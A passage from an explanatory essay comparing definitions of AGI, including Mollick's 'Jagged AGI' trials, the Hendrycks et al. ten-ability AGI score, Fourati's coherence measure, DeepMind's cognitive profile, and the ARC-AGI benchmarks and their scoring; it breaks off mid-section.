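- dealing with people who act in bad faith, for example while running a vending machine that someone is trying to scam
- learning from experience over more than about a week, or judging how confident to be in a statement.

If Todd is right about these, a system could meet the expert tier that Chen and colleagues describe and still fall short of doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. He also thinks calling such a system AGI has a downside. People expect AGI to transform the economy, so if they hear it has arrived and see little change, they may stop preparing for the more capable kind. That is a reason to use the term carefully, but it has no bearing on what the models can do. His list describes the models of last spring, so parts of it are probably out of date.

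The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick tried a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, before its public launch in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. This leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. Even by this narrower definition, his verdict was "almost", which he calls Jagged AGI.

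In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this, so Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two companion apps to learn how its lights and controls worked, then wrote six playable games on the first try.

In another trial, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning, before the work goes out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan at the end of a semester. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.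 The trial shows that Fable can plan a business, but Mollick stopped before the business could take anyone's money, so it didn't test whether Fable can run one.

The failures were clearest when Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. Fable's first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. The next was a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of a poem's rhythm without checking what Auden had said about it. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions for the problems. The finished site covered 35 major works, and he found no major errors in it.

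These trials are good evidence of breadth but weaker evidence of level, because Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and had no human experts do the same work for comparison. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it.

Mollick had already used the label in April 2025, when he called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of Jagged AGI because they were superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted in Willison, 2025). A label that fits models a year and a half apart can't mark when AGI arrived, but comparing the two uses helps show what changed. The older models made simple errors, and it took an expert to work out where they could be trusted. Mollick says Fable's gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, and he finds them harder to describe.

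Jaggedness matters even when a model's average is excellent. Suppose a firm receives ten equally common types of invoice, and two models each process 90% of the invoices correctly. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other is perfect on nine types and always wrong on the tenth. If the firm knows which type the second model gets wrong, it can give those invoices to a person and trust the model with the rest. Otherwise, it must check everything. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that machines fail in different ways from people, so human intuitions about what a system will get wrong next are often badly mistaken.

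### What "most tasks" means

Most of these definitions use a phrase such as "most tasks" or "almost all tasks", which means taking a fraction of some total. An invented example shows how much depends on the total. Suppose a model matches experts on 80 of 100 listed tasks, and those 80 tasks take up 35% of the hours that people work. The share it has mastered is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

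where $s_i$ is 1 if the model matches experts on task *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of the task. If every task has the same weight, the share is 80%, and the model does most tasks. If the weights are working hours, it is 35%, and the model doesn't. The 20 tasks it can't do fill 65% of the hours, so each of them takes up on average more than seven times as much time as one of the tasks it can do.

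Another problem with counting tasks equally is that someone must decide where one task ends and the next begins. If the person who writes the list splits each of the 20 hard tasks into five parts, and the model can't do any of the parts, its share falls from 80 out of 100 to 80 out of 180, or 44%, so the same model no longer does most tasks.

Hours are harder to manipulate, but they change once people use the model. If a firm hands all 80 tasks over to the model, its staff will spend all their hours on the other 20, and a new survey would put the model's share at zero. Anyone who uses hours therefore has to say when the survey took place. Hours are probably the better weights for measuring how much human work a model could take over, but equal weights make more sense for measuring the range of a mind, because they count rarely used abilities as much as common ones.

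The choice of a list of tasks can also decide the result before anyone tests a model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim covers information tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and on which performance can be quantified. Nobody has a good way to quantify whether a course on poetry is joyless, so requiring quantifiable performance would remove many of the tasks on which Mollick found Fable weak. Morris and colleagues want a broader list that includes tasks people value in real life, including for social and artistic reasons, even if these are harder to grade, and they want testers to keep adding new ones.

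Some researchers doubt that the tasks on such a list share any underlying general ability. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If she is right, calling a system "general" only means that it can do a long list of tasks, and arguments about AGI are largely about which tasks to include.

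### Which humans

The choice of reference human matters most for specialist skills. Suppose one adult in 200 can translate a Polish contract into English, and GPT-12 does it better than 60% of those people.

| Reference human | GPT-12's result on the contract | Similar standard |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Better than 99.8% of all adults | Burnell and colleagues, who propose a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
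| Skilled worker | Better than 60% of translators | Competent AGI |
| Best expert | Worse | Superhuman performance |
| All humans together | Worse, since people can divide the work and check each other | Genewein and colleagues, who compare superintelligence with large organisations of people |

The same translation can be nearly unbeatable when compared with the work of all adults, but only slightly above average when compared with that of people who can translate. The choice of comparison group matters less for everyday tasks, because almost every adult has the skill. A system that can't book a decorator falls short of the median adult in either group.

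Keeping to one reference human is harder than it seems. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert, which should mean that it beats 90% of people who can draw. But they justify the rating by saying that its pictures are better than most people could draw, which compares it with people in general, most of whom can't draw well.

Todd prefers skilled workers because employers rarely hire people at random. But each task has its own group of skilled people, so a Competent AGI has to match the median lawyer at law, the median accountant at accounts and the median translator at Polish, which no one person can do. Chen and colleagues compare the models with individual people, who are good at a few things and poor at most others. The difference between these standards probably explains much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived, since the best current models cover far more subjects than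 any one person but don't yet match a specialist in each of them.

The comparison also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. A reader who commented on Todd's post pointed out that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and still more with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI. Under their stricter rule for combining results, a system that lags behind people in even one broad mental ability doesn't match the generality of human intelligence, however well it does in the others.

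### Where the three versions land

People who think AGI is already here would have to count all three versions of GPT-12 as AGI, since even the fixed model is at least as general as the chatbots of 2023 and far more reliable. DeepMind's levels distinguish between the versions better.

The fixed model would reach the Expert level or higher on self-contained questions. If such questions make up most of the task list, and picking up a skill within one conversation counts as learning, it is at least a Competent AGI. A list based on what skilled adults do in a working month would contain many tasks that last longer than a conversation or need tools, and the fixed model might well stay at the Emerging level on it. This second list fits the framework better because Morris and colleagues want tests to resemble real tasks.

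The project agent has a good claim to be a Competent AGI. The framework classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, so skills the agent keeps in written notes should count if they work. The quality of its work is still uncertain, because an agent can run a project for weeks and still produce something accurate but dull. It qualifies if most of its projects are as good as the median professional's.

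The learning agent has to meet the same standard of quality, but it clearly learns. Its skill with robots makes it more general, though no level requires that skill. Its advantage over the project agent on this scale therefore depends on how many skills people can't capture in notes.

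## Matching the mental abilities of an educated adult

Anyone who defines AGI by a list of tasks has to justify the choice of tasks. Psychologists already have a list of mental abilities, developed over more than a century of testing people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list for machines. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth.

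The group of 33 includes the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory they used. It also includes Gary Marcus, and Forrester's analysts had this definition in mind when they criticized him.

### The theory behind the definition

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from factor analysis, in which researchers give many different tests to many people and look for tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle are usually good at another, but not especially good at spelling, the two puzzles probably draw on an ability that spelling needs less.

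The theory has three layers. The top layer is a single general factor, included because people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do better than average on the others. The middle layer has broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a hidden rule or finding a way through a maze. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the best-supported model of human intelligence, and nearly all the major individual IQ tests now follow it to some degree.

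*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and several kinds of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the bodily ones, split long-term memory into storing and retrieving, and ended up with ten. Each is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
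|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information while using it | 2% | 4% |
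| **Long-term memory storage** | **Keeping new information after the conversation ends** | **0%** | **0%** |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling what it knows quickly, without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
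| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

### How a system earns its points

The definition comes with a collection of tasks rather than a fixed benchmark. Testers can use the best test available at the time, and anyone can grade a system and publish the result. A new test can replace one that has leaked into the training data, so the definition can stay useful longer than a single dataset. But because testers choose their own tests, two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

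Each ability is divided into smaller ones, usually worth one to four points. The two points for science, for instance, depend on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. A model gets one point for the top mark in physics, chemistry or biology and a second for the top mark in another of the three, but nothing extra for more advanced knowledge.

Induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, is worth four points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles with one piece missing. The tester presents some puzzles as pictures and others in words, and each form is worth up to two points. For each form, a system gets no points if it scores below the human median, one point if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it scores at the 90th percentile or above.

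To get full marks, a system therefore has to beat about nine in ten people at these puzzles and know undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus. Many well-educated adults would not meet these requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a college degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly for stating exactly which humans it compares machines with, but this seems generous, because a person who scored 100% would be more capable than the educated adult the definition names.

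The pass marks also make some zeros look worse than they are. GPT-5 got zero for visual reasoning, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 43.8% for the older GPT-4o and 88.9% for the average person. (Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors.) The improvement earned no points because the pass mark is 80% and a system must also pass four other tests.

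GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories, by contrast, reflects an almost complete lack of the ability. In these tests, the system learns something in one session and has to use it in another. It might have to match faces with names after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, reproduce a limerick exactly, or use a made-up cipher when someone mentions its name. Other tests last a week. For example, a system asked to use the Oxford comma on Monday should still be using it the following Monday without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tests because both had fixed weights and began every session afresh.

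### What has happened to the score since

The definition is more than a year old, and both scored models are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's web page. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, also takes its machine scores from the 2025 table. Nobody seems to have published a full AGI score for GPT-6 Astra or its competitors, so 57% should not be quoted as the current state of AI.

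The table does show where a newer model could gain. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the later progress on FrontierMath would add nothing to the total. The 43 missing points were in the following areas:

- 10 for memory storage
- 7 for speed
- 18 for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, with 6 each
- 8 for hearing, reasoning and general knowledge, with 4, 3 and 1 respectively.

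Khoja and Hiscott reviewed these gaps in October 2025 and thought ordinary research and engineering could close nearly all of them. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and passing requires a rate below 5%. But Anthropic's models at the time did so much less often, which suggested the problem was solvable. Hearing probably lagged because the large companies hadn't prioritized it. Sesame AI, a small startup, already had better voice models than they did.

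Memory storage was the exception. Khoja and Hiscott thought it needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024, but smaller than the invention of the transformer, the design on which today's language models are built. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even a system that is perfect at everything else can't score above 95% without getting more than half the points for memory storage, so Khoja's forecasts also depend on that breakthrough.

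Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, invented its own notation in unfamiliar puzzle environments and worked more efficiently than the median person. But it discarded the notation after one use and couldn't build on it in later tasks. One would expect this from a model that still can't store memories. This limited evidence doesn't replace the 48-hour tests, and a harness that saves notes might have changed the result.

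### When one ability is missing

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total AGI score can be misleading. A system that is perfect at nine of the ten abilities but stores no memories would score 90%, yet they write that it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

The trouble comes from the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for any weakness. Other averages are less forgiving. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals and is stricter still. If memory storage is at one tenth of the human standard and the other nine abilities are perfect, the three averages are:

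$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{9 + 0.1}{10} = 91\%$$

$$\text{geometric} = (1^9 \times 0.1)^{1/10} \approx 79\%$$

$$\text{harmonic} = \frac{10}{9 + 1/0.1} \approx 53\%$$

The same machine could therefore be nine tenths of the way to AGI or only about half, depending on which average we use, and the test results give no basis for choosing one.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, responds by using a whole range of averages at once. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the generalized mean is

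$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. It doesn't work at exactly *p* = 0, where the geometric mean takes its place. The final measure is the average height of the curve between the two ends:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

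A system with ten equal scores gets the same result at every *p*, so its curve is flat. The more uneven the scores, the more steeply the curve falls as *p* decreases. Fourati applied the formula to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published, which total 58% for GPT-5.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
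| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶ to prevent this. He describes this number as a minimum detectable competence, but its size is arbitrary and greatly affects the result. If he had counted a zero as 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%.

The coherence measure depends heavily on scores near zero. By Fourati's formula, the imaginary system with nine perfect scores gets about 38% with no memory storage and about 77% with memory storage at one tenth of the full score. That change adds 39 points to the coherence measure but only one to the ordinary average. The 39-point rise seems too large, because under the scoring rules one tenth could mean that the system can now recall a shopping list and nothing else.

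Fourati argues for strictness because mental abilities depend on one another. People use working memory to reason, for example, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems. These matches are weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't measure the same thing, and someone who preferred the ordinary average could look for a benchmark on which GPT-5 scores 58%.

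The argument about weak parts is better, but how much a missing ability matters depends on the job. A model needs to remember last week to keep a firm's books, but not to answer one tax question. No single average can be right for both jobs, which is a good reason to look at the ten scores separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise.

### DeepMind's profile

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 leaves out the total altogether. Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

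- perception and generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention, learning, memory and reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as test scores. Speed isn't on the list, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it in every area.

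The tasks for each faculty should be private, so that developers can't have trained on them, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because machines sometimes fail tasks like these. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education should take the same tests under the same conditions. The system's result for each faculty is a percentile, the share of the sample that it outperforms.

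Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring below the median of a human sample in even one of ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. They expect a system above the median in all ten to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested, but they would still want further checks because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

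The median profile is more demanding than it sounds, because most people don't have it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Because they are related, the real share must be higher, but it is surely far below half. A machine with this profile would be more evenly capable than most people in the comparison group. Hardly anyone would have the 99th-percentile profile.

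So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues drew profiles of only three systems, all imaginary, and they found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Google ran a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests, to fill these gaps and also to find tests for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with entries open from March 17 to April 16, 2026.

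One of the winners was Turn Bench, a set of simple games for testing executive functions, which zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. Partway through, the goal changes. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, noted that its farm would not be ready in time and called building it a critical mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

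In the battle games, players have to discover which creatures beat which others, and in some versions the rules reverse without warning. All five people who tried these games found them quite trivial, but they were hard for some leading models. However, five people are too few to calculate the percentiles that DeepMind's framework requires.

raman369ai (2026), in *Prajna-Bench*, tested metacognition in seven models with 100 questions, each asked in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 0.58, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.53. Scores like these rank the models, but they can't go into a profile until a large sample of people has taken the same test.

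### Do human categories fit machines?

Both frameworks take their categories from research on people. This is a particular problem for the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because its categories come from factor analysis, which studies how people differ. If everyone had an ability to the same degree, factor analysis would not detect it, however important it was. Almost everyone can remember on Tuesday what a colleague explained on Monday, so tests for people measure how much they remember. The test designers did not have to allow for a candidate who could do calculus but remembered nothing from the day before.

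Factor analysis groups tests together because the same people do well on them. Machines may not follow the same pattern, and GPT-5's scores suggest that they don't. Of the ten parts of speed, GPT-5 got the full point for reading, writing and arithmetic, and zero for the other seven, most of which involve images, sound or moving a pointer. Its working memory was perfect for text, partial for images and absent for sound. Someone designing categories for GPT-5 from scratch would probably start with text, images and sound, and might not treat speed as a single ability.

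A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's puzzles in picture form, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when the same puzzles were described in words, which put them ahead of most people. When an engineer enlarged puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark without changing their logic, models' scores dropped sharply, though people would hardly notice the difference. The models probably struggled with these reasoning tests in large part because they had trouble perceiving the puzzles.

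Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They begin with humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They concede that reasoning tests, which predict a person's results on other mental tests, may not do so for an AI. They also give all ten abilities the same weight because nobody knows which matter most in a machine. That is sensible, but it isn't evidence that hearing matters as much as reasoning, so the difference between 57% and, say, 65% doesn't have a very clear meaning.

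Burnell and colleagues also concede that some aspects of human thought will likely turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will likely develop abilities not on the list. Language models already take in text directly, without eyes. The framework describes only what a system can do, so a machine needn't do it in a human way. zxsimon, despite winning a prize for such a test, finds it odd to credit language models with cognitive abilities at all. zxsimon also points out that psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test results to success at work, but there is very little such evidence for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish this link for language models.

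These objections weaken the case for the total score more than the case for the list of human abilities. If AGI means matching an educated adult, a system that can't remember yesterday doesn't qualify, whether or not "memory storage" is a natural category for machines. The list still sets the requirement, though it may be a poor guide to why a system fails or which of its other abilities will fail next.

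The decision to leave out physical skills is also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The exclusion isn't complete, since the speed tests include moving a mouse pointer and the visual tests include producing pictures, which most people can do only with a pencil or some other tool. They defend the pictures as a stand-in for imagination. Still, the general idea is reasonable, because few people would say that a paralysed mathematician had lost her intelligence.

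"A Definition of AGI" excludes economic value from its test because a product can make money without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has by earning billions of dollars. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. By these definitions, AGI could arrive before or after any particular effect on the economy. People who care mainly about jobs will find that unhelpful, but it separates the question of what an AI can do from the question of how it affects the economy.

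One omission seems accidental. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. An educated adult notices that a bill is overdue without being asked. Apart from a few memory tests, such as the one with the Oxford comma, a system can earn its points by acting only when instructed.

### Scoring the three versions

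The fixed model does not match an educated adult, even if its perfect exam results extend to pictures, sound and speed, because it has no memory between conversations and gets zero for memory storage. Its AGI score is therefore at most 90%, or about 38% on Fourati's measure. On DeepMind's profile it would be near the bottom of the human range for memory. The bookkeeping firm would recognise the problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues propose testing for it by asking for a balance sheet in a format that someone explained earlier in the week.

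The project agent's result depends on whether its notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for the memory tests and regard searching stored documents as a way of covering up a missing ability. If the agent's files are an external tool, it also scores at most 90%. DeepMind's framework is more favourable to it, because testers would assess the whole system, however its memory works. But people would get the same tools, so the agent would have to do as well as the median adult with a notebook. It would also need to pass the learning tests, and some of those involve improving a skill through practice, which is hard to do by writing things down.

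The learning agent is the only one of the three with a clear way to score 100%. Continual learning doesn't guarantee that score, since a system could get steadily better at accounting and still be unable to repeat a limerick it heard two days ago. If it also passes memory tests like that one, it is AGI by this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for controlling robots. DeepMind's list includes control of a body, but only as one small part of generation, so the ability to learn is almost all that sets the learning agent apart under either framework.

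## Learning new skills as efficiently as people do

Learning is only one of the ten abilities on DeepMind's list, and memory storage is worth a tenth of the points in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Some researchers would give learning far more weight, because a system that learns quickly enough can pick up the other skills it lacks. By their standard, GPT-12's skills at release would matter less than how fast it could learn new ones.

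### A formula that nobody can compute

Shane Legg, who came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

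- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the person or machine whose intelligence we want to measure.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment $\mu$.
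- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards after weighting.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and at 20 bits the weight is about one in a million. To get a high score, an agent therefore has to do well in many simple environments rather than master one elaborate game. It enters each environment without knowing the rules, so it has to learn them as it goes.

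Nobody can calculate the score, because nobody can calculate $K$ in general. To show that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers can estimate the score from a sample of environments, but the estimate depends on the sample and on the programming language they use to measure length.

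Even if we could compute the formula, it would be of limited help in deciding whether GPT-12 is AGI. It ranks agents on a scale with no human reference point, so no score marks where AGI begins.

### Chollet's case against measuring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that AI researchers were wrong to treat great skill at a task as a sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill by writing expert knowledge into a program or training it on an almost unlimited supply of examples. A program that has played millions of games of Go will be superb at Go, but we learn very little from this about how it would handle a newly invented game.

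Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that its developers didn't prepare it for. His full formula is long, but for a fixed level of skill its core is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of} \; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with. Experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system has already encountered.

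Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both learn to sort a new kind of invoice with 95% accuracy. One needs five examples and the other needs 5,000. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equal, while Chollet's measure would put the first well ahead. (It wouldn't be a thousand times ahead, because the priors also count in the denominator.)

Chollet's full formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's. As a practical substitute, he made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he later co-founded, now maintains the tests. The foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do.

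### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no words or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs deeper reasoning. For example, a rule may have several steps, or a shape may stand for an instruction. People take about five minutes per puzzle.

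Human scores depend heavily on who took the test. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two early testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but they were probably not typical people. The 1,729 crowd workers in an independent study averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two people had to be able to solve each puzzle in two attempts or fewer. The average person scores 60% on it, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

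The table combines figures from that post, Chollet's summary quoted in Willison (2024), ARC Prize (2025) and ARC Prize's current results page. From July 2026 onward, each row shows the best result in a family of models.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing | – | – |
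| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | – | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness |

For four years, larger models trained on more text made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores jumped when OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering, though it had also trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose from 3% to over 90% in about fifteen months.

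The foundation suspects that developers achieved some of this skill in the way Chollet described. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC's files use that colour code, but nobody had told the model so in the test. This suggests that Gemini had been trained on a lot of ARC data, though it doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

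### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The foundation set up its own studio to make the games and kept 110 of them private. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models.

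ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people and concludes, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that everyone can. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished it.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. Under the rule in the April 2026 version of the technical paper, the score for a level is

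$$S = \min\left(1.15, \; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions:

| Actions by the AI | Efficiency | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
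| 12 | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

Squaring makes the penalty steep. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the marks instead of half. The last row is theoretical in the official runs, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person and scores the level zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Imagine a model that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and four times as many on the fifth. Its score is

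$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + (4 \times 0.25) + (5 \times 0.0625)}{15} \approx 49\%$$

although it has finished the whole game. A score of 49% therefore doesn't mean that a model failed half the games. The overall score is the average over all games, and no game can contribute more than 100%, even if the AI beats the human baseline on every level.

People who give up on a level don't affect its baseline, so the baseline is harder to match than an average tester's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

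### One model, two scores

OpenAI published that estimate in July 2026, while trying to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol was so bad at the games. Sol had helped settle open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game, but it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

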